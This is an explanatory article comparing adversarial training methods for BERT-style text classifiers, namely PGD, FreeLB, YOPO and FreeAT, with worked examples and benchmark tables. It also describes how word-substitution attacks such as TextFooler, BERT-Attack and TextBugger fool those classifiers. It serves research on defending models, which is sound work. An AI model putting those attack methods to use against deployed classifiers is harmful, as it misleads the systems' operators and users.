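# Adversarial Training of Language Models with Embedding Perturbations: PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT Compared

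## How is adversarial training carried over from images to text?

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. For each training example, a program searches for a small change that raises the model's error, and the training step then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite the change. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too faint for a person to see. They later applied it to models that classify text, for instance by the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news item, or whether one sentence follows from another.

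Words cannot be adjusted in small steps the way pixel values can. Most methods for text therefore leave the words as they are and add a small vector, the perturbation δ, to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. The best known are PGD (projected gradient descent), which comes from work on images; FreeLB, which makes fuller use of the gradients that PGD computes; and InfoBERT, which adds terms from information theory to the training objective. People use these methods to raise accuracy on ordinary text and to make models harder to fool with altered text, but a method that achieves one may not achieve the other.

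### Tokens, embeddings and fine-tuning

Many of the experiments use BERT, a language model from Google, or close relatives such as RoBERTa. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model takes in text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rare ones are split into several pieces. The model has a vector of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's embedding. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two standard versions. The model adds two more vectors to it: a position embedding, which encodes where the token is in the text, and a segment embedding, which encodes whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair.

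The sums then enter a transformer encoder, a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version). Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the sequence, weighting some more than others. Every sequence starts with a special token, and the last layer's vector for that token is used as a summary of the whole text for classification.

Training has two stages. Pre-training hides 15% of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text and trains the model to predict them. Fine-tuning adds one small output layer and continues training all the model's parameters on labelled examples of a particular task. Both stages reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with each parameter.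 The backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the input embeddings. Adversarial training depends on this gradient because it points in the direction in which a small change to the embeddings increases the loss fastest.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness of image classifiers to the way small changes add up across many inputs. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. But suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, and each input can change by at most ε. Moving every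 input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum the most. For n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, the increase is εmn. With 10,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum increases by 10.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and altered images, its error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Two control networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

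Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that later work on text adopted. They write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The attacker's task is the inner problem, which is to find the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. Training addresses the outer problem of finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε.

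Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method approximates a solution in a single step. PGD takes many smaller steps, and whenever a step leaves S, it moves the perturbation back to the nearest point inside. To test these approximations, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that an attack with access only to gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence is experimental and concerns images, so it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In vision, such gains in robustness tend to reduce accuracy on clean images.

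The min-max form offers a guarantee. If the inner maximum is low for an input, no perturbation in S can fool the model on it, though perturbations outside S still might. Choosing S is much harder for text than for images, where an attacker can really make a small change to every pixel.

### Why a word cannot be nudged

In its simplest numerical form, a word is a vector with a 1 at its vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else. Changing the 1 to 0.99 gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The smallest real edit replaces a character or a whole word. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that readers usually notice such edits, and that replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

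One could still define S as the set of texts made by replacing words with synonyms, but this set is enormous. With 50 candidates for each of the 43 words in an average news item, it holds more than 10^73 texts, and no gradient leads directly from one to the next. Adversarial training also assumes that the original label is still correct for the altered example. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that nobody knows how to ensure this for word replacements without human judges, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Some researchers still train on real substitutions, but they can cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

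*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) avoided both problems by perturbing the embeddings. An embedding is a list of real numbers, so a program can shift it by any amount and use the gradient to choose the direction. The paper's classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that reads words one after another. Transformers have since largely replaced LSTMs.

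They first had to close a loophole. A perturbation of fixed size matters less when the embeddings are large, so a model could defeat the training simply by inflating its embeddings. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalise them. From each embedding they subtract the vocabulary's mean embedding, and they divide the result by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data. They then join the normalised embeddings of a text into one long vector s and take a single step:

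r = −ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s

The vector g points towards higher probability for the correct label, so the minus sign makes the perturbation r point towards lower probability. Dividing by the length of g gives r a length of ε. Training then minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed text, treating r as a constant and not backpropagating through its computation.

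On IMDB, a set of 50,000 labelled film reviews, this lowered the error on the 25,000 unaltered test reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer mistakes. Random perturbations of comparable size, applied to the same labelled reviews, lowered it only to 7.20%, or about 48 fewer. The gap arises because a random vector in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and so barely changes the loss. For a text of 43 tokens with 768 numbers each, the perturbation has 33,024 entries, and a random direction typically has less than one hundredth of the gradient direction's effect.

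The training also changed the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because pre-training had placed the two words close together for fitting into the same sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth-nearest. Words of opposite sentiment have to move apart so that a small shift doesn't turn a positive review into a negative one.

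Miyato and colleagues also tried virtual adversarial training, a version that needs no labels. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, regardless of the correct label, and penalises that change. With 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews, it lowered the IMDB error to 5.91%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a much smaller set of review snippets, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled examples had outweighed the few labelled ones.

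None of these figures measures performance under attack. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a regulariser, a constraint during training that helps a model do better on new data. They expressly did not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker who types text cannot reach the embedding layer. Later papers kept the technique but went back to measuring it as a defence, so the link between small shifts in embeddings and real word changes had to be tested by experiment.

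### Projected gradient descent on embeddings

Zhu and colleagues describe how to apply PGD to a transformer. The model receives X + δ in place of X, where X is the matrix of a text's token embeddings, with one row per token, and δ is a perturbation of the same shape. Only the word or sub-word embeddings are perturbed, not the position and segment embeddings. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they do not normalise X. The model could therefore in principle weaken the perturbation by enlarging its embeddings, though fine-tuning starts from embeddings whose scale was set in pre-training and usually lasts only a few epochs.

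The training objective is the same min-max problem, but S is now the set of all δ whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries) is at most the radius ε. The radius therefore limits the total change to the whole text. If n tokens share the change equally, each one moves by ε/√n, but the gradient can also concentrate most of the change on a few tokens.

From a starting point such as δ = 0, each step computes

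δ(t+1) = Π [ δ(t) + α g(t) / ‖g(t)‖ ]

where g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at δ(t), and α is the step size. Dividing by the norm makes every step exactly α long, however steep or flat the loss is. The form of the step follows from treating the loss as locally linear. Under that assumption a short move d changes the loss by the inner product of g and d, and among all moves of length α this product is largest when d points along g. (If the limit applied to each entry separately, as it does for pixels, the best move would follow the signs of the gradient instead, which gives the fast gradient sign method.) The symbol Π stands for projection. It leaves δ alone if the norm is within ε, and otherwise multiplies the whole matrix by ε/‖δ‖, which shortens δ without turning it.

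We can work through the procedure by hand with a small model. The text has two tokens, with embeddings x₁ = (0.5, 0.2) and x₂ = (−0.1, 0.4). The score is w·(x₁ + x₂) with w = (1, 2), and a positive score means a positive review. The embeddings add up to (0.4, 0.6), so the score is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. The correct label is positive, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is about 0.18. We use α = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, and start from δ = 0.

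The loss falls as the score rises, with a slope of −1/(1 + e^1.6), or about −0.168. Each token's row in the gradient is this slope times w, which gives (−0.168, −0.336). The gradient's Frobenius norm is about 0.531. Dividing by this norm makes each row (−0.316, −0.632), so a step of 0.1 moves each token by (−0.032, −0.063). The norm of δ is now 0.1, which is inside the radius, so no projection is needed. At the new point the gradient is larger, but it points the same way because the score is linear in the embeddings. The next step therefore doubles δ to a norm of 0.2. This exceeds the radius, so projection multiplies δ by 0.15/0.2 = 0.75.

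| Stage | Change to each token | Norm of δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.600 | 0.184 |
| After step 1 | (−0.032, −0.063) | 0.100 | 1.284 | 0.245 |
| After step 2, before projection | (−0.063, −0.126) | 0.200 | 0.968 | 0.322 |
| After projection | (−0.047, −0.095) | 0.150 | 1.126 | 0.281 |

The model still classifies the text correctly, but the probability it gives to the right label has dropped from 83% to 76%. Training now computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters at the perturbed embeddings and takes an ordinary step to lower the loss. The slope of the loss is about −0.245 there, compared with −0.168 without the perturbation, so this easy example has an almost 50% larger effect on the parameters.

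In this toy model, PGD finds the worst case because the loss always rises fastest in the same direction. A transformer's gradient changes from point to point and differs between tokens, so PGD takes several short steps instead of one long one.

PGD makes training slower because each ascent step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. With K steps, it uses K of these passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the model, while ordinary training needs only one. Three steps therefore require about four times as much computation. Zhu and colleagues put the increase for multi-step training at an order of magnitude, which they considered catastrophic for large language models. The finished model runs at its usual speed because PGD adds perturbations only during training.

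Zhu and colleagues also call an adversary that perturbs embeddings "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, since it can make changes that no choice of words produces. This is true only if the radius is large enough to include the word changes too. In the example above, replacing the first token with the second moves its embedding by 0.63, more than four times the radius. A model can resist every perturbation within 0.15 and still fail on that swap. Training inside a small ball may help against word substitution indirectly, by smoothing the model's response around each text, but the min-max guarantee does not cover it.

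### How researchers measure robustness

Robustness tests therefore use real changes to text. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defence methods, defines the two main measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack program has tried to change the prediction. Papers often add the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts for which the program changed the prediction, and the average number of queries the program sent to the model, which is higher when the model is harder to attack.

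Most of the figures come from three attack programs. Each finds the words that most affect the model's prediction, then alters them one at a time until the prediction changes. All three programs need only the scores that the model returns, not access to its internals.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It measures each word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 synonyms using word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It also discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much, as judged by a separate network that compares sentences. If any remaining synonyms flip the prediction, TextFooler picks the one of these that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the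 synonym that most lowers the score for the correct label and goes on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model to find candidate replacement words. The attack ranks the words in a sentence by masking each one, then feeds the whole sentence to an ordinary pre-trained BERT and takes its most probable predictions at the chosen position. It leaves the original word visible at this stage because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The candidates suit their context better than entries from a synonym list, but BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

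TextBugger tries four spelling changes and one word replacement on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a character that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with a near neighbour in a vector space. It keeps the edit that worsens the model's prediction most. A model with a fixed word list may treat "fo0lish" as an unknown word, even though a person can read it easily.

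Ordinary fine-tuning offers little protection against attacks that change words. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model with a clean accuracy of 94.2%. TextFooler cut this to 12.5% by changing 22% of the words on average, and BERT-Attack cut it to 10.6% by changing 15.4%. On IMDB reviews, which are about 215 words long, BERT-Attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing only 4.4% of the words, or nine or ten per review.

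Accuracies under attack depend heavily on what the attacker may do, so they are comparable only when the attackers worked under the same limits. In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text. They allow at most 50 candidates per word, changes to no more than 30% of the words in AG News or 10% in IMDB, and a number of queries up to 50 times the length of the text. Under these rules, the accuracy of a plain BERT on AG News fell from 94.5% to 19.1% under TextFooler, 23.5% under TextBugger and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack was the weakest of the three here, although it was stronger than TextFooler in its inventors' own comparison. Its altered news items in that comparison had an average similarity of only 0.63, so a minimum of 0.84 probably rules out many of its most effective changes.

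Results also depend on which model the attacker worked against. All the figures above come from direct attacks, in which the program queries the model being evaluated. A transferred attack tests a model on texts altered to fool a different one. It takes less computation, because the same texts can be reused for every model, and it is usually easier to withstand. The image classifiers of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 under transferred attacks, against 89% and 46% under direct ones.

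Some of the datasets are for classifying the sentiment or topic of a single text. The others are for entailment, also called natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another sentence or passage (the premise). Most entailment datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI from image captions and hypotheses that people wrote for the dataset (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Williams, Nangia and Bowman compiled MNLI from ten genres of written and spoken English (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Its test data have a matched part, from genres that also appear in training, and a mismatched part, from other genres. For *SciTail*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark used only existing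 sentences, taking the hypotheses from science exam questions and their candidate answers, and the premises from the web. The SciTail split sizes below come from *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* (2021).

SST-2 and MNLI also belong to GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. GLUE also includes RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 training pairs. Researchers upload their test-set predictions to a server for scoring, but many comparisons between training methods use the public development sets instead.

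| Dataset | Text and task | Labels | Size | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film review sentences, sentiment | 2 | 67,000 training, 1,800 test | One sentence |
| MR (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film review snippets, sentiment | 2 | 9,000 training, 1,000 test | 20 words |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, sentiment | 2 | 25,000 training, 25,000 test | 215 words |
| AG News | News titles and descriptions, topic | 4 | 120,000 training, 7,600 test | 43 words |
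| SNLI | Image captions, entailment | 3 | 570,000 pairs in all | Premise 18 words, hypothesis 8 |
| MNLI | Ten genres, entailment | 3 | 393,000 training, 20,000 test | Premise 21 words, hypothesis 11 |
| ANLI | Passages mostly from Wikipedia and news, entailment | 3 | 162,865 training, 3,200 test | Premise of several sentences |
| SciTail | Science questions and web text, entailment | 2 | 23,596 training, 2,126 test | Two sentences |
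| GLUE | Nine tasks, including SST-2, MNLI and RTE | Varies | 634 to 393,000 training per task | Varies |

Unlike the rest, ANLI is adversarial by construction. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, showed paid writers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. Other people then checked that the label was right. One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which the model labeled neutral although the correct label is entailment.

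The collection ran for three rounds, first against BERT and then against successively stronger versions of RoBERTa. A BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 91.3% on SNLI but 19.8% on the ANLI test set, below the 33% expected from guessing. Part of that gap arises because the first-round test set consists entirely of examples that this same model had got wrong. RoBERTa, with the ANLI training data added, reached 53.7%. For any model that was not used in the collection, ANLI works much like a transferred attack. Its difficulty comes more from inference and unusual phrasing than from swapped synonyms, so gains on ANLI and under TextFooler are evidence of different abilities.

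## What does FreeLB do differently from PGD?

Each ascent step in PGD's search for a perturbation requires a backward pass through every layer to the embeddings. The same pass could also produce the gradients for each layer's parameters with almost no extra computation, but PGD computes those only once, at the final perturbation. FreeLB (short for "free large-batch" adversarial training) collects the parameter gradients from every ascent step and updates the model with their average.

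### FreeAT and YOPO

Two methods for images had already used the discarded gradients. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, which later papers call FreeAT. After each backward pass, FreeAT changes the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. One pass allows only one ascent step, so FreeAT trains on the same minibatch (the small group of examples used for one parameter update) several times in a row. It divides the number of passes through the training data by the number of repeats, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on each minibatch eight times in a row had 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack after 785 minutes of training. Training with seven-step PGD gave 45.8% and took 5,418 minutes.

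FreeAT's weakness is that it updates the model while still searching for the perturbation. If a pass with parameters θ₀ and perturbation δ₀ produces θ₁ and δ₁, the next pass trains θ₁ on δ₁, even though δ₁ comes from a gradient computed at θ₀. Zhu and colleagues call this the "stale gradient" problem and expect it to be worse when steps are large. FreeAT takes very large steps, moving every pixel by the full radius each time. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa on RTE, one run in five failed to converge, although one PGD run in five also failed on another GLUE task. FreeAT also does not reset the perturbation between minibatches, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out. This suits images better than text, because images in a dataset usually share one size, while a perturbation computed for the words of one sentence has no obvious meaning for the words of the next.

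Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed YOPO (*You Only Propagate Once*), which adds up the parameter gradients from all the full passes and applies them in one update after the search ends. YOPO also reduces the computation the search needs. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a product of two factors. One is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output, which requires a pass through the whole network. The other is the first layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to its input. YOPO holds the first factor fixed for several perturbation updates and recomputes only the Jacobian each time.

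YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes with three updates each, so it updates the perturbation 15 times with roughly the computation of five full passes. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, it reached 48.0% accuracy under the 20-step attack after 476 minutes of training. Ten-step PGD training reached 47.0% in 2,713 minutes, and FreeAT with eight repeats reached 47.0% in 667 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues later matched YOPO's accuracy by using the same network and batch size with ten repeats.

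Zhu and colleagues doubt that YOPO's repeated updates work as intended. If the first layer is linear, its Jacobian is constant. The other factor in each update is also fixed, so the updates are identical and amount to one longer step. The original image experiments used a linear first layer, a convolution. Zhu and colleagues also object that the theory behind the updates assumes a loss with continuous second derivatives, while the networks in the experiments used ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

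FreeLB drops the repeated updates and keeps the accumulated gradients. Accumulating gradients was not new. Zhang and colleagues had already listed among YOPO's advantages that intermediate perturbations "are not wasted", and YOPO with a single update per pass is very close to FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to transformer embeddings, combined it with dropout, and provided evidence that it improves language models.

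### The algorithm and its objective

For each minibatch, FreeLB works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀. Each entry is uniform between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of entries in δ. Set the accumulated gradient g₀ to zero.
2. For t = 1 to K, run one forward and one backward pass at the perturbed embeddings X + δ(t−1). This gives a gradient for the parameters and a gradient for the perturbation.
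3. In the same round, add the parameter gradient, divided by K, to the total: g(t) = g(t−1) + (1/K) ∇θ L.
4. Still in that round, use the other gradient for an ordinary PGD step of length α, with projection, to obtain δ(t).
5. After K rounds, update the parameters once: θ ← θ − τ g(K), where τ is the learning rate.

Dividing by √N gives the starting perturbation a norm of about ε/√3, or 58% of the radius, whatever the length of the text. This perturbation is large but points in a random direction, so it changes the loss very little. FreeLB keeps the parameters fixed during all K rounds, so every perturbation comes from gradients of the same model that will be trained on it. This avoids the stale gradients of FreeAT.

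In round t, FreeLB trains on δ(t−1), the perturbation from the round before. The model therefore learns from δ₀ up to δ(K−1), but never from the strongest perturbation, δ(K), which the algorithm computes in the last round and discards. With K = 2, a setting that Zhu and colleagues used on several tasks, half of each update comes from random noise and the other half from a single ascent step. Training on δ(K) as well would take one more pass, making the total the same as for K-step PGD. At equal compute, the fair comparison is between FreeLB with K steps and PGD with K − 1. Both reach δ(K−1), but PGD trains on that point alone, while FreeLB gives it a weight of only 1/K.

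In the film review example from the previous section, suppose FreeLB uses K = 3 and, for simplicity, starts from δ = 0 as PGD did. It trains at scores of 1.600, 1.284 and 1.126, where the slopes of the loss are −0.168, −0.217 and −0.245, an average of −0.210. Two-step PGD also uses three passes but trains only at the last point, where the slope is −0.245. The slope is 25% steeper with FreeLB and 46% steeper with PGD than when training on the unaltered text. FreeLB is therefore a milder form of adversarial training than PGD at the same radius and step size.

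Zhu and colleagues write the objective that FreeLB approximately minimises as

min over θ of E [ (1/K) Σ max over δ(t) in I(t) of L(f(X + δ(t)), y) ], with the sum running from t = 0 to K − 1

Here f is the model, and I(t) is the set of perturbations within αt of the random start δ₀ and within ε of zero. For t = 0 the set contains only δ₀, so the first term is the loss at a random point. With each step the sets extend α further from δ₀, but never beyond ε from zero. PGD's objective has one maximum over the whole ε-ball, while FreeLB averages K maxima over regions of increasing size.

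The average also explains the "large-batch" in the name. Ordinary training would make the same update if each text in the batch appeared K times, each time with a different perturbation. With 32 texts and K = 3, the virtual batch has 96 inputs, but the program processes the copies one after another, so it doesn't need the memory for a batch of that size. Copies of a text have the same words and label, so the 96 inputs carry much less information than 96 different texts would. The developers call the equivalence approximate in the notes to their code, *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020).

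| Method | Full passes per visit to a minibatch | Parameter updates | Perturbations used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, K steps | K + 1 | 1 | Only the last |
| FreeAT, K repeats | K | K | All K, each computed for slightly older parameters |
| YOPO, K passes | K | 1 | K, with several first-layer updates between passes |
| FreeLB, K steps | K | 1 | The random start and the next K − 1 |

FreeLB is "free" only in comparison with PGD. It does not shorten training as FreeAT does, so it needs about K times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. This still deters some people. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on separating formal logic from content. With a smaller model, FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a penalty on inconsistent predictions that needs less computation. The developers then left FreeLB out of the larger model's training to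 save time. Others still use FreeLB as a baseline, as *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) does with K = 3.

### Why the dropout mask has to stay fixed

Dropout is a common regulariser that switches off a random selection of a network's units, called a mask, in each forward pass during training. RoBERTa uses dropout in fine-tuning, which interferes with the search for a perturbation. If every pass draws a new mask, every ascent step works on a different network. The step from δ(t−1) to δ(t) follows the gradient under the old mask, but the model then trains on δ(t) under a new one. This resembles the problem of stale gradients in FreeAT, except that the network changes through random masking instead of learning.

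Zhu and colleagues draw one dropout mask per minibatch and keep it for all K steps, so the search for a perturbation increases the loss of a single network, and the parameter gradients come from that same network. Ordinary dropout training already minimises the average loss over random masks by sampling one at a time, so one mask per update is still a valid sample of that average, even when it is reused for K passes.

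They tested the change by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on three small GLUE tasks. In CoLA, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or not, and its score is a correlation where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. In MRPC, it classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the median of five runs on the development sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
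|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeLB, new mask at each step | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB, same mask throughout | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
| YOPO, 3 passes with 2 updates each | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO, 3 passes with 3 updates each | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

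Keeping the mask accounts for about 40% of FreeLB's total gain on RTE, half on CoLA and two thirds on MRPC. This implementation detail, which many users might overlook, therefore seems to matter about as much as the adversarial training itself, although the difference is larger than the spread between runs only on CoLA.

Varying the mask can also help. *R-AT* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2022) computes a perturbation in one step, passes the perturbed text through the model twice with different masks, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. Neither mask matches the one that produced the perturbation, yet a BERT model trained this way scored 79.6 on the GLUE test sets, slightly above FreeLB's 79.4. A mismatched mask weakens the perturbation, but using the variation between masks can evidently make up for that.

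When comparing FreeLB with YOPO, Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the "first layer", because a purely linear layer would have made the repeated updates pointless. They also divided the step size by the number of updates so that both methods moved the perturbation equally far. FreeLB outperformed YOPO on all three tasks, and YOPO did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC.

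On five larger or easier GLUE tasks, Zhu and colleagues left YOPO's step size undivided, and most of the gaps between YOPO and FreeLB nearly vanished. On MNLI, FreeLB scored 90.61 and the two-update version of YOPO scored 90.59. They suspect that the larger total step helped YOPO, but the tasks were also different, so the results do not confirm this. The experiments give good reason to leave out the extra updates, which required more computation and brought no benefit. But because YOPO ran with settings chosen for FreeLB, they do not show that FreeLB would beat a carefully tuned YOPO.

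### How much can a small perturbation raise the loss?

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB makes a model more stable in the embedding space. For each example they looked for the largest possible increase in loss near the original embeddings:

ΔL(X, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) − L(f(X), y)

They searched for this maximum with 2,000 steps of PGD, far more than training typically uses. A short search could make a model look stable just because its loss surface is too rough to climb quickly. In a preliminary check, they started the search from 100 random points, and it converged to almost the same value each time. This suggests the search is reliable, though a worse perturbation could still exist.

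The test compared three RoBERTa-large models per task, one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, one with PGD and one with FreeLB. It covered only examples that all three classified correctly (227 for RTE, 850 for CoLA and 355 for MRPC). For each example, Zhu and colleagues began with a radius slightly above the one used in training and reduced it until a reference model withstood the 2,000-step attack. This choice favours the reference model, so they ran the test twice, first with the FreeLB model as reference and then with the PGD model. The table shows medians in units of 0.0001. The last column, which is not in their paper, divides the first increase by the loss on the unaltered text.

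| Task | Training | Increase, FreeLB as reference | Increase, PGD as reference | Loss on unaltered text | Increase relative to that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| RTE | PGD | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| CoLA | PGD | 128.2 | 130.1 | 436.1 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.4 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
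| MRPC | Ordinary | 102 | 102 | 19 | 5.4 |
| MRPC | PGD | 57 | 57 | 54 | 1.1 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 36 | 36 | 27 | 1.3 |

FreeLB has the smallest increase on every task, whichever model sets the radius. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FreeLB makes models more robust in the embedding space than PGD does.

On CoLA, however, the PGD model's loss rose about 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, although PGD training is supposed to prevent such a rise. Zhu and colleagues do not explain this, but one clue is that the PGD model's loss on unaltered text was already 84 times as high as the ordinary model's. Its loss of 0.0436 means that it gave the right label a probability of about 96%, compared with 99.95% for the ordinary model. The PGD model was less certain but no less accurate, scoring 70.84 on the CoLA development set, against 69.91 for the ordinary model and 71.40 for FreeLB.

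Lower certainty inflates the measure. When a model is nearly sure of the right answer, its loss curve is almost flat, so a given drop in the score adds very little to the loss. The same drop adds much more when the model is less certain. But it multiplies any small loss by roughly the same factor, so the proportional change in the last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the PGD model on CoLA is much more stable than the ordinary one, and FreeLB is slightly ahead of PGD on RTE and CoLA but behind on MRPC. The calculation is rough because it divides one median by another, but it removes most of FreeLB's large advantage over PGD, while both methods still do better than ordinary fine-tuning.

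Medians also don't show the individual examples that an attacker would look for. On RTE, with the PGD model as reference, the increases in loss had a standard deviation of 1.11 for FreeLB and 0.18 for PGD. With FreeLB as reference, the standard deviation was 0.16 for FreeLB and 1.01 for PGD. An increase of 0.69 is enough to turn near certainty in the right answer into an even chance, so each model seems to have failed badly on a few examples within a radius that the other could withstand.

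Greater stability did not always bring higher accuracy. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the least stable of the three but the most accurate, at 91.67% compared with 91.17% for the other two. The ranking in the embedding space also does not reliably hold for attacks that change words. On SICK, an entailment dataset, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports that PGD was 1.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than FreeLB under all three attacks it used, but 2.6 points less accurate on clean text.

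### Does the theory of invariance explain the gains?

Zhu and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason why FreeLB should lose less accuracy than PGD between training data and new data. They rely on a theorem from *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016). If a classifier's output stays the same under T different transformations of its input, the gap between its training error and its expected error may be smaller by a factor of up to √T. FreeLB trains on up to K perturbations of different sizes, while PGD trains on only one. With K = 3, the factor would be at most about 1.7. Zhu and colleagues offer this as intuition, and the theorem's conditions don't support a stronger claim.

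The theorem covers a fixed set of transformations that never change the label, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees, and the classifier must respond identically to every transformed version. FreeLB's perturbations differ for every example and change as the model learns, and training makes the model's responses more similar but not identical.

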